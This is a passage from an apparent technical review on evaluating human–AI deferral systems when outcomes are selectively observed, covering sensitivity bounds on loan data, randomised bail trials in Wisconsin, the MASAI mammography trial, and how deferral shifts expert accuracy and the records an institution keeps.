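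A cap of Γ on the odds also implies a cap on outcomes, because refused applicants can then default at most Γ times, and at least 1/Γ times, as often as approved ones. But Rambachan and colleagues argue that caps on outcomes are easier to defend, because it is hard to reason about how unrecorded information affected the choices of judges, doctors or managers. A loan may also depend on several choices in a row, including the applicant's decision to accept the offer.

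They applied their method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which had led to a loan. A credit score trained on those loans had an AUC of 0.637 under unconfoundedness. If the other applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar borrowers, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, using a score that allowed for a ratio of up to 2 would change the decision for 10.1 per cent of all applicants.

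Some conclusions held under a larger cap. The score's average squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. This gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Such a breakdown value measures how strong the hidden information would have to be to overturn a result. A ratio of 1.69 is plausible. At the German lender Kreditech, the ratio for rejected applicants was probably about three, although recorded features would explain part of it.

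### Adding facts from outside the log

Institutions sometimes know the overall rate of an outcome even when they cannot observe it in individual cases. Balachandar and colleagues used such a rate in their study of mammograms, in which 51 per cent of the women had a mammogram and about 3 per cent of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers used national statistics to set the rate among all the women at 2 per cent, which implies a rate of about 1 per cent among untested women. This estimate is very sensitive to errors in the overall rate. If the overall rate were 2.5 per cent, the rate among untested women would double to about 2 per cent.

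Their model also includes an "expertise constraint", which assumes that certain features, such as a patient's height, affect the chance of a test only through the patient's risk of disease. The researchers proved that fixing one of the model's parameters never makes the others less certain on average. In simulations with 200 datasets, both constraints generally gave narrower and more accurate estimates, although the expertise constraint did not improve the estimate of how much unobservables varied. The researchers simulated the data from the same model they then fitted, so these results do not show what happens when doctors behave differently from the model.

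Knowing the overall repayment rate is less useful for comparisons. Suppose the lender in the loan example learns that 74 per cent of all applicants would repay. Then 200 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, and the officer's accuracy is exactly 74 per cent. But those 200 could include all of the 100 disputed applicants or none of them, so the deferral system's gain could still be anywhere from −10 to +10 points. The overall rate would narrow that range only if it implied that more than 300 or fewer than 100 of the refused applicants would have repaid.

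Information about the disputed applicants is more useful. Rambachan and colleagues discuss proxy outcomes, such as whether someone who was refused a mortgage defaulted on a credit card. Suppose that card and loan defaults match for 95 per cent of approved applicants, and that the lender assumes the same for refused ones. If 20 per cent of the 100 disputed applicants defaulted on their cards, between 15 and 25 per cent would have defaulted on the loan. The deferral system would gain between 5 and 7 points. Leniency instruments can also narrow the range, and they don't need the assumption about the proxy.

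### Training a deferral system for the worst case

The methods described so far evaluate an existing system. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) uses the marginal sensitivity model to train a new one. Unlike the earlier methods for logged decisions, its method treats the expert's private information as a reason to defer.

Let y be the loss from a past decision, so that lower values are better, and let C be the cost of an expert's time. The method looks for the model π and deferral rule g with the lowest value of

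max over W of Σ { g(xᵢ) · (yᵢ + C) + (1 − g(xᵢ)) · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) · Wᵢ · yᵢ },

where each weight must satisfy

1 + (1/p̂ᵢ − 1)/Γ ≤ Wᵢ ≤ 1 + Γ · (1/p̂ᵢ − 1).

The full version also rescales the weights for each action to average one. The 1 in each weight limit represents the logged case, whose outcome is known. The rest of the limit represents similar cases in which the expert acted differently, and only this part varies with Γ. During training, the program ranks cases by loss and finds the most damaging weights by giving the largest losses the highest weights allowed and the others the lowest. It then adjusts the model and the deferral rule, and repeats both steps.

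Gao and Yin illustrate the method with a toy case in which all records look the same, but half of the cases have a sign that only the expert can see. When the sign is present, action A has a loss of −2 and action B a loss of 0. When it is absent, A has a loss of 0 and B a loss of −1. The expert chooses the better action 80 per cent of the time, for an average loss of −1.2. A model cannot see the sign, so its best policy is to always choose A, for an average loss of −1.

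An evaluator who ignores the sign would replace the expert with a policy of always choosing A. The sign was present in 80 per cent of the cases where the expert chose A, so the logged losses for A average −1.6, which looks better than the expert's −1.2. The expert's odds of choosing A were 4 to 1 with the sign and 1 to 4 without it, compared with even odds overall, so the correct cap is Γ = 4. With this cap, the worst-case loss for always choosing A is −1, and the method rightly keeps the expert. With a cap of 2, the worst case under the rescaled weights would be about −1.33, and the method would replace the expert. It makes the right choice only when the cap is above about 2.7.

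The general guarantee also requires the true propensities to lie within the cap. If they do, and the worst-case loss is lower than the experts' loss, the deferral system will outperform the experts given enough data.

In their main simulation, Gao and Yin gave the experts hidden information equivalent to a cap, Γ, of about 12 and tested the method with caps from about 1 to 55. With low caps, it performed about as well as methods that ignored hidden information. With caps near the true value, the deferral system beat the experts working alone. A model trained for the worst case without deferral almost never beat them. When the simulated experts differed in how much they knew, a version that chose which expert received each case did better still.

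Two further tests used simulated experts with real features, one from applications for home-equity credit and the other from a large trial of stroke treatments. For the stroke data, the researchers had to estimate each patient's outcome under the treatment they did not receive. Two of the three experts had almost no hidden information and the third had a moderate amount. The method did best when it had the correct cap for each expert. When the caps were too high for two of them, it did worse but still improved on a policy of never treating (or, in lending, never approving). Methods that assumed unconfoundedness improved on that policy for credit but not consistently for stroke.

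The last test used five real annotators' labels of scientific sentences. The researchers created hidden selection by deleting the top fifth of outcomes under one action and the bottom fifth under the other. The method performed best across a wide range of caps, even though this selection did not follow the pattern the method guards against.

These results support the method when hidden information helps the expert and the cap is roughly right. In the main simulation, the hidden information was which of the two actions would turn out better, so it could hardly mislead the expert. The results are weaker evidence for using the method with experts who act on irrelevant or misleading impressions, as many of the bail judges in New York seem to have done.

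### When one rule beats another whatever the missing outcomes

A regulator may want to know whether any other rule would be both more accurate and fairer than the one a bank uses now. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* addresses this question without any cap. It measures accuracy separately for two groups, and fairness by the difference between their approval rates. A rule is on the accuracy–fairness frontier if no other rule improves on it in one respect without doing worse in another. The difference in approval rates does not depend on outcomes, so missing outcomes leave only the accuracy of each rule uncertain.

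The method tests whether the current rule could be on the frontier by filling in every missing outcome with the value that would make that rule correct. This is the worst case for any alternative rule, in both groups at once, so an alternative that is still more accurate will be more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are. The paper proves that whenever the current rule fails this test, a single alternative improves accuracy for both groups under every possible set of missing outcomes, without widening the gap in approval rates.

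For example, suppose a bank's scoring rule would refuse all 100 applicants of a certain kind, but loan officers overrode it and lent to 70 of them, of whom 60 repaid and ten defaulted. Even if the other 30 would all have defaulted, approving all 100 would be correct for 60 applicants, and refusing them all would be correct for 40. Approval is therefore correct for at least 20 more applicants than refusal. If the officers had lent to only 45 and 40 had repaid, the bank could not be sure that approval was more accurate, because the other 55 might all have defaulted.

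The current rule must use only recorded features, so a bank could test its scoring rule this way but not its loan officers. The method also requires every kind of applicant to include some who repaid and some who defaulted. The paper was still a preliminary draft in October 2026, with empirical applications and the statistical test for this version under development.

### Where the cap comes from

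The main objection to sensitivity models is that the size of the cap cannot be determined from the log. Suppose we change Gao and Yin's toy case so that there is no hidden sign and the expert tosses a coin. In 80 per cent of cases, action A has a loss of −2 and action B has a loss of −1, and each has a loss of 0 in the rest. The log would look the same as before, but always choosing A would now give an average loss of −1.6. An analyst using a cap of 4 would keep this expert, who should be replaced, while one using a cap of 1 would have replaced the expert in the original case, who saw the hidden sign.

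Evaluators usually calibrate the cap against recorded features. The statisticians Jesse Hsu and Dylan Small published a method for this in 2013. In its simplest form, the evaluator hides an important recorded feature, measures how much difference that makes, and assumes that unrecorded information matters no more than the hidden feature did.

The size of the cap depends on which difference the evaluator measures. The earlier lender approved 80 per cent of 600 salaried applicants and 30 per cent of 400 self-employed ones. If the record left out employment, every applicant would seem to have approval odds of 1.5 to 1. The true odds for self-employed applicants were 3.5 times lower, which suggests a cap of 3.5. But if refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same kind of employment, 8.5 per cent of them would have defaulted, compared with 6 per cent of approved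 applicants, which suggests a cap of 1.4. The second cap is lower because employment strongly influenced the officers' decisions but predicted repayment fairly weakly.

Calibration can also set the cap too low. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the evaluator's only useful feature is the model's decision. Using it raises the expected default rate among refused applicants from 10 to 22 per cent, which suggests a cap of about 2.2. The deferral system's gain would then appear to be between 6.4 and 8.4 points, when it is 5. The cap is too low because the officer's private information mattered more than anything in the record. This is likely to be common where deferral is worthwhile, since private information is one of the main reasons to defer.

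So calibration can show that a cap is implausibly small more easily than it can show that one is large enough. If hiding a single recorded feature moves the result by a factor of 2, a conclusion that breaks down at a cap of 1.2 is fragile. If a conclusion holds up to a cap of 6, the evaluator still has to argue that nothing unrecorded is that important. It helps to state the breakdown value in terms that experts can judge. In the loan example, a ratio of 6.1 means that more than half of the 100 disputed applicants would have defaulted, and a loan officer may have a view on whether that is plausible.

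Researchers can sometimes test a cap directly with other data, such as the outcomes of defendants whom lenient judges released or of borrowers Kreditech did not score.

### When caution keeps the status quo

Requiring a new arrangement to be better even in the worst case favours whichever arrangement is already in place. In the loan example without a cap, the deferral system might be 10 points worse than the officer, so a cautious lender would keep the officer. A cautious lender already using the deferral system would keep it, because the officer might be 10 points worse than the system.

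Rambachan and colleagues rank decision rules by their guaranteed score rather than by their guaranteed improvement on current practice. The officer and the deferral system tie by this standard, since each is certain to be right about at least 540 applicants. The lender could then choose between them on other grounds, such as cost.

Comparing a new system with experts in the worst case also favours strictness. As in the microlender example, the log can prove that some approvals were mistakes, but without further assumptions it can never prove that a refusal was. Only changes that refuse more people can therefore pass the test. A court using this test for bail decisions could justify jailing more defendants but never releasing more, however many of those in jail would have appeared in court.

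Including the cost of the expert's time can change the result. In the loan example, the deferral system leaves 900 of the 1,000 decisions to the model and, in the worst case, makes 100 more mistakes than the officer. If the model's decisions cost almost nothing, the lender still gains from using the system in that case when each of the officer's decisions costs more than a ninth of what a correct decision is worth. If they cost less, the better choice depends on how many of the 100 disputed applicants would repay, and the lender can find out only by lending to some of them.

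## Randomised trials

In the loan example, the officer refused 100 applicants whom the deferral system's model would approve. The lender could test the model's decisions by approving a random 50 of these applicants. About 37 would repay and 13 would default. The lender would lose money on the defaults, but the results would be enough to show that approving such applicants is better than refusing them. Courts and hospitals can rarely randomise the decision itself, since nobody would accept jailing a defendant at random. They can randomise something less drastic, such as whether a judge sees an algorithm's advice or how many radiologists read a scan.

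### Measuring mistakes that nobody sees

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, work out what a court can learn by showing judges an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of cases. A judge makes a mistake by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by restricting someone who would have committed none. Randomising shows whether the advice makes the second kind of mistake more or less common, even though the mistakes themselves remain unobserved.

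Take 100 defendants in each group, with invented numbers.

| Per 100 defendants | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 62 | 58 | −4 |
| Released, new crime | 18 | 16 | −2 |
| Restricted, would have committed no crime | unseen | unseen | +4 |
| Restricted, would have committed a crime | unseen | unseen | +2 |

Chance aside, random assignment gives both groups the same share of people who would do no harm if released. The judge either releases or restricts each of them, so if correct releases fall by four, wrongful restrictions must rise by four. If 70 people in each group would do no harm, wrongful restrictions rise from 8 to 12. If 80 would, they rise from 18 to 22. The advice adds four wrongful restrictions and prevents two wrongful releases, a net increase of two mistakes per 100 defendants. The total number of mistakes without advice could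 be anywhere from 18 to 38.

If a wrongful restriction costs ℓ times as much as a wrongful release, the change in expected loss is

change in wrongful releases − ℓ · change in correct releases.

With ℓ = 1 this gives −2 + 4 = 2. With ℓ = 0.5 it gives zero, so someone who thinks a wrongful release twice as bad as a wrongful restriction would be indifferent to the advice. (One line of the published derivation has a sign reversed, but the theorem itself is correct.)

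This result holds however much unrecorded information judges use, because the trial randomises the advice and requires no assumption about how judges choose. It still requires that the advice affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that advice in one case not influence the judge's decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the second assumption more believable.

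An institution could test a deferral system in the same way by randomly assigning each case to the expert alone or to the system. In the example with 1,000 applicants, 540 of the officer's loans are repaid and 60 default, a difference of 480. Under the deferral system, 615 loans are repaid and 85 default, a difference of 530. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives the system's true gain, 50 correct decisions per 1,000, or 5 percentage points. The worst-case bounds could only place this gain between −10 and +10 percentage points. But the lender would need about 2,500 applications in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of this size.

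### The Wisconsin bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that began in 2017. The county was testing the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a random half of hearings.

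The published analysis, from September 2025, covers 1,891 first arrests. According to counts in an earlier draft by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation decided differently from it in 284 of 943 cases (30 per cent), including 195 in which they released someone for whom the tool recommended cash bail. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often.

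Showing the recommendation had no statistically significant effect on wrongful releases, wrongful bail or overall mistakes when the outcome was a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could have missed an important effect. The power analysis in their *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval extends about seven points either side of the estimate. If the advice changed decisions only in the 5.6 per cent of cases where agreement rose, and every change was right, mistakes would fall by 5.6 points. A trial of this size would detect such a fall only about a third of the time.

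These were also interim data, from around 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results to illustrate their method. The full trial ran to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the scores again shifted decisions modestly. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, judges gave signature bonds to 45 per cent when they saw the scores and 58 per cent when they did not. Most of the difference was made up by bail of $500 or less. In the group with scores, 28 per cent of defendants committed a new crime, against 27 per cent in the other group, and the time people spent in jail before their cases ended did not change significantly either.

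Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the scores may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail may have done little to deter misconduct. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. If so, it matters less which defendants get bail, and the definition of a mistake becomes doubtful. The accuracy analysis counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, including people who would also commit one on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only what would happen after release without bail.

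The assumption that scores affect behaviour only through the bail decision may also not have fully held in the trial. Prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the scores too, and the tool gave advice on supervision, such as regular check-ins. If judges who saw a high score released the person with closer supervision, a signature bond came with different supervision in the two groups, and correct releases could rise or fall without an equal change in wrongful bail.

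### Bounds for the algorithm alone

The algorithm did not set bail for any defendant in the Wisconsin trial, so the trial measures the effect of its advice more directly than its performance. Evaluators can compare the algorithm with the judge on the cases where they disagreed. In the group without advice, evaluators know the outcomes of the 195 people whom the judge released although the algorithm recommended bail. The judge also imposed bail on 89 people for whom the algorithm recommended release, and nobody knows what they would have done if released.

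Suppose that a quarter of the 195 committed a new crime, the same rate as in the whole sample. Following the tool would then have prevented 49 wrongful releases and caused 146 wrongful bail decisions, a net increase of 97 mistakes. If none of the 89 would have committed a crime, the tool would also have corrected 89 mistakes, leaving it with 8 more than the judge. If all 89 would have committed one, the tool would have made 186 more mistakes than the judge.

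The other half of the trial narrows this range. Judges who saw the advice imposed bail on a smaller share of the people recommended for release, 70 in 948 cases, so more of those people's outcomes are known. Because the groups are alike, these outcomes limit what the 89 could have done. Even without using recorded features, the range for the difference in accuracy shrinks from 19 percentage points to at most 15. The bounds are much wider when a model would release many of the people judges restrict. Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined Pennsylvania sentencing records. In 27 per cent of all cases, a model predicted no rearrest for someone a judge had imprisoned. No judge had seen the model's predictions, so there was no second group to narrow the range, and every interval included zero.

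In Wisconsin, the bounds show that the tool alone would have wrongly imposed bail significantly more often than the judge, with no clear difference in wrongful releases. For non-white defendants, it would also have made more mistakes overall. For the whole sample, the judge was clearly better only if a wrongful bail decision is weighted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a wrongful release. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio of these weights from 0.01 to 100.

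However, if wrongful bail is more than about twice as bad as wrongful release, giving everyone a signature bond is better than the judge's decisions. Anyone who prefers the judge to the tool in order to avoid wrongful bail is therefore close to preferring no cash bail at all.

The bounds work for any rule that evaluators can run on the recorded cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, to decide each case from the facts that the tool uses. It too would have wrongly imposed bail substantially more often than the judge, and the difference in wrongful releases was again mostly insignificant. The test used only one prompt and an old model. A newer model might set a more sensible threshold, but it would still lack whatever else the judge learned.

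Ben-Michael and colleagues then learned a deferral rule, based on the risk scores, for when the judge should follow the tool. The rule defers to the tool only where doing so lowers the expected loss even if the unseen outcomes are the worst possible for the tool. To keep the rule simple, they also required it to change in only one direction as risk scores rise.

The resulting rule follows the tool only for people who have fairly high scores for missing court and new crime, plus a warning for violence. It guarantees only about 0.4 fewer mistakes per 100 cases. As with the worst-case comparisons of lenders, the test makes it easier to justify extra restrictions than extra releases. A separate rule for when to show judges the recommendation would also show it only for high-risk people, and would prevent an estimated one mistake per 100 cases.

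### Why New York and Wisconsin point in different directions

A model in New York appeared able to cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, whereas following the tool in Wisconsin would have led to more unnecessary bail. These findings can both be right because the studies compared different things.

The biggest difference may be how strict each algorithm was. Kleinberg and colleagues set their model to jail the same share of defendants as the judges did, so the comparison tested only how well it ranked defendants. The Wisconsin tool had its own threshold. Among defendants whose judges did not see its advice, it recommended cash bail for 36 per cent, while the judges imposed it on only 25 per cent. If 25 of every 100 people would commit a crime, a tool that recommends bail for 36 will be wrong about at least 11, however well it ranks them. Angelova and colleagues,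 who also matched release rates, likewise found that most judges did worse than the algorithm.

The Wisconsin tool was probably also worse than the New York model at ranking defendants by risk. It is a general-purpose formula with ten inputs, whereas the New York model learned from several hundred thousand local cases. Danser and colleagues found that rates of missed court dates rose only modestly with the Wisconsin tool's scores. Nobody has reported how a model trained like the New York one would do in the Wisconsin trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method could test such a model at the judges' own bail rate, although 1,891 cases would leave a lot of uncertainty.

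The choice of outcome seems to matter less. The New York study predicted missed court dates, while the published Wisconsin analysis concerns new crimes. But the 2024 draft also analysed missed court dates in Wisconsin. For that outcome, the judge was clearly better than the tool when wrongful bail was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongful release, close to the threshold of 1.78 for new crimes. For violent crime the threshold was 0.35. Only 5 per cent of defendants committed a violent crime, so nearly everyone a strict tool restricts on that ground would not have committed one.

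The decisions also differed. The New York study compared release with jail. In Wisconsin, some people paid their bail and went free, while some with signature bonds stayed in jail because another authority had asked to hold them. The Wisconsin analysis counts bail that fails to prevent a crime as correct, whereas the New York simulation assumes that a jailed person cannot miss court. So a court could not use either result to predict what a different tool would do under that court's rules.

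### Breast screening: from past cases to a trial of routing

The Wisconsin trial tested advice, while tests in breast screening have examined routing, or how much human attention each case gets. Google DeepMind's CoDoC, published in 2023, adds a deferral rule to an existing diagnostic model. Its developers evaluated it on past cases. The rule doesn't need the images, because it learns from the model's confidence score, a clinician's reading of the same image, and whether a biopsy or other follow-up found disease (Google DeepMind, 2023).

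On past cases from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration and missed the same share of cancers. It would have cut clinicians' work by 66 per cent. The records were unusually complete for a test of deferral because clinicians had read every scan, including those CoDoC would have left to the model, and the labels did not rest on a reader's opinion alone.

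The test was still open to verification bias, because the label for a woman whom both readers cleared depends on whether a cancer was found later. If the model correctly flagged a slow-growing tumour that the readers had missed, an evaluator without long follow-up would count it as a false alarm. The test also assumed that clinicians would read the deferred scans as they had in their ordinary work.

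Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test full deferral, in which the model decides some cases alone. It also tested routing and advice together. If the marks on the images helped radiologists find more cancers, that gain could have hidden harm caused by the routing. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, which used the AI as an independent third reader. Its radiologists did their own readings without knowing the AI's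 results, which keeps their judgement separate from the AI's.

The table shows MASAI's latest results. The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), and the detection rates come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
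|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity, per cent | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Specificity, per cent | 98.5 | 98.5 |

The AI arrangement reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. It found 29 per cent more cancers without significantly more false positives.

### Why interval cancers matter most

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next is due, usually because it causes symptoms. Interval cancers make up around 30 per cent of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. They are especially valuable for evaluating routing because they reveal some of the cancers that screening missed. The number of cancers found at screening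 is a selective label because it depends on which women the radiologists recall for further tests, whereas an interval cancer comes to light whether one radiologist or two had read the scan.

They also take time to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes MASAI's first safety analysis, which covered 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading, but these rates could not show how many cancers they had missed.

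Random assignment gave both groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet the known cancers, found at screening or between screenings, came to 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the standard group. The standard group must therefore contain more undiagnosed cancers. Some would surface at the next screening, and others might never cause harm. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra detection has not yet reduced interval cancers.

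The same problem affects sensitivity, which here is the share of known cancers that screening found. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been 78 per cent, compared with 74, because radiologists found more cancers at screening. The position paper argues that there is a real clinical benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Early detection should find such cancers, but their type alone cannot show how many would have become dangerous.

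ecancer, a news site, reported that AI support reduced breast cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12 per cent. The trial does not establish a reduction. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18, and the difference amounted to about 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the rate would not rise by more than 20 per cent, and the upper limit of 18 per cent just met that standard. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, and fewer large ones, 38 against 48. These differences point in a reassuring direction, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

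These differences are small partly because better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31 per cent). At that rate, about 29 of the 93 or so interval cancers in MASAI's standard group would have been visible on the original scan, so the trial had few avoidable mistakes with which to compare the two arrangements.

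MASAI nevertheless provides much stronger evidence than a test on past cases, because radiologists worked under the new arrangement and doctors followed up both groups. It supports the conclusion that a programme can use this form of AI support instead of a second reader on most scans without a large increase in missed cancers.

### Other thresholds, other experts and rare harms

A trial measures the effect of the threshold its organisers chose. In MASAI, an evaluator could learn something about sending more scans to two radiologists by scoring the standard group's scans as well. Assignment was random at every score, so women with a score of 9 who had one reader and AI support are comparable with women with the same score who had two readers. The trial offers no such comparison for sending fewer scans to two radiologists, because nobody with a score of 10 had only one reader.

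MASAI offers even less support for letting the AI clear low-risk scans alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the software version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of screen-detected cancers. If only scans with that score had gone to a radiologist, the other 12.9 per cent would have been missed at that screening. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of screen-detected cancers, but both versions gave it to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers. A software update therefore changes which scans get a second reader, and the trial's results may not apply exactly to the new version.

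The results also depend on who makes the decisions. A Swedish radiologist reading alone with AI support may miss fewer cancers than a less experienced radiologist elsewhere, and Dane County's judges may respond to a risk score differently from judges in another court. In an earlier bail trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues cite, a simple risk tool combined with telephone reminders raised the share of defendants released without bail from 14 to 60 per cent, with no significant change in missed court dates. The reminders may explain part of that result, but the change in decisions was far larger than in Dane County.

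Even a trial the size of MASAI can fail to detect rare harms. Suppose a fault makes the software miss one cancer in every 20,000 screens. It would add about 50 interval cancers for every million women screened, but only two or three in a group of 53,000, too few to distinguish from chance.

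## Systems in use: how deferral changes the experts and the data

MASAI measured radiologists while they worked under the new arrangement. Most estimates from past records instead assume that experts will do as well on deferred cases as they did on similar cases before the system existed. Experiments give several reasons to doubt this assumption. It is also harder to check once the system is running, because deferral changes which decisions and outcomes an institution records.

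### What people know about a deferred case

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. Their model sorted the photographs and deferred about 1 per cent to people, which would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to three at most. On past labels, one volunteer was 96.1 per cent accurate and the model 97.2 per cent, and the two combined seemed more accurate than either alone.

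The experiment tested whether people do as well when they know about the system as when they don't. The 198 participants each judged whether 80 deferred photographs contained an animal. The researchers picked the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time with no message and 61.9 per cent when told only that the AI had deferred, which raised their advantage over the model from 8.4 to 11.9 points. The published averages imply about 56.5 per cent when participants saw only the model's prediction, and about 59 per cent when they saw both the prediction and the deferral message.

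Showing the prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9 per cent, on photographs the model got wrong, and raised it by 5.1 points on the others. If these two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help on deferred cases only if the model was right on more than about 63 per cent of them. Deferral rules select the cases on which the model does badly, so a prediction that helps people in general can still lower their accuracy on deferred cases.

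By contrast, every participant in a pilot study in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) became more accurate with guidance from a language model, and the guidance helped even when the model was wrong.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult, but they did not measure how long people took. Each participant also saw all four kinds of message in one session, so the word "deferred" set some photographs apart. The effect may fade in a real queue, where every case is deferred.

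### The mix of deferred cases

Deferral can also change the mix of cases the expert sees. Pesenti and colleagues trained three common deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3 per cent of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10 per cent of all X-rays, they deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of those showing a collapsed lung. If the test images had the same mix of cases as the training images, the condition was four to five times as common among deferred X-rays as among all X-rays.

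In their galaxy experiment, people who saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies correctly classified about 72 per cent of the smooth ones and, judging by their overall score, 78 per cent of the others. At those rates, they would be correct on about 73 per cent of a set that was nine-tenths smooth and 77 per cent of a set that was nine-tenths non-smooth. People who actually saw such sets were correct on only about 65 and 66 per cent, respectively. An evaluator who carried over accuracies from the balanced set, even separately for each class, would have overestimated accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points.

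Participants did worse on whichever class was more common. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. In the unbalanced sets, the longer the run, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched answers. Earlier research on airport screening and mammography found the reverse, that people miss rare targets, so an evaluator can't assume which class will have more errors. The participants here were crowd workers who got no feedback and no warning about the mix, and experienced staff might adjust to it.

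### Workload and drift

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model an expert whose accuracy depends on how many cases the system has already sent. After a short warm-up, accuracy follows the curve

b + (a − b) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − m)]),

where ρ is the number of cases handled so far, a is peak accuracy, b is the level that a tired expert falls to, m is the point halfway down and k sets how steep the fall is. One of their example curves starts at 90 per cent, rises to 100 and then falls towards 70. In a session of 100 cases, that expert would be right about 96 per cent of the first 20 cases but only 81 per cent of all 100.

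A hospital that measured this expert in sessions of 20 cases and then deferred 100 a day would therefore overestimate the expert's accuracy by 15 points, while one that measured full days and then deferred only 20 cases would underestimate it. Fatigue also breaks an assumption behind the potential outcomes used so far, because whether the expert gets a case right depends on how many others the system deferred earlier. The harm to later cases has to be subtracted from the benefit of deferring a case.

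Zhang and colleagues trained a deferral rule that accounts for experts' workload so far, and it outperformed existing methods. But they simulated the fatigue, assuming that experts do not recover during a session or tire faster on hard cases. Because a deferral system leaves experts with the harder cases, the number of cases may understate how tiring their work has become.

Experts can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Mou and colleagues found nine annotators of the CIFAR-10H photographs whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions, even though they had passed the dataset's attention checks. A rule based on such an annotator's average accuracy over the whole session defers to them too little in the first half and too much in the second.

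Mou and colleagues then replayed the real answers of three annotators. A rule that tracked how each annotator changed over time was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than one that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from patterns over time that the rule learned in training. Feedback on recent answers matters more when an expert departs from the usual pattern, but the system gets it only for cases it defers. If the system stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no evidence that the expert has recovered.

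### When the system decides what gets recorded

The model's mistakes can go unrecorded in the same way. Suppose users of a platform adopt a new insult that the model confidently classifies as harmless. The system does not defer those posts, so no moderator rules on them. Moderators may keep doing well on the posts they receive, and the platform's records look as good as before. In fraud detection, as Leitão and colleagues point out, people may change their tactics in response to the system, and the institution can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase through.

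Automation can also remove the variation between judges that earlier evaluations relied on. If one model replaces dozens of judges for routine bail cases, lenient judges no longer release some of the defendants the model would detain, so evaluators can't learn from those defendants' outcomes.

Retraining on such records can make a model worse while its measured performance improves. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove this with a simple example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (October 2026). Every loan applicant would repay. One-tenth belong to group A and nine-tenths to group B. The model has a single adjustable number, and raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for A and lowers B's by the same amount. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50 per cent.

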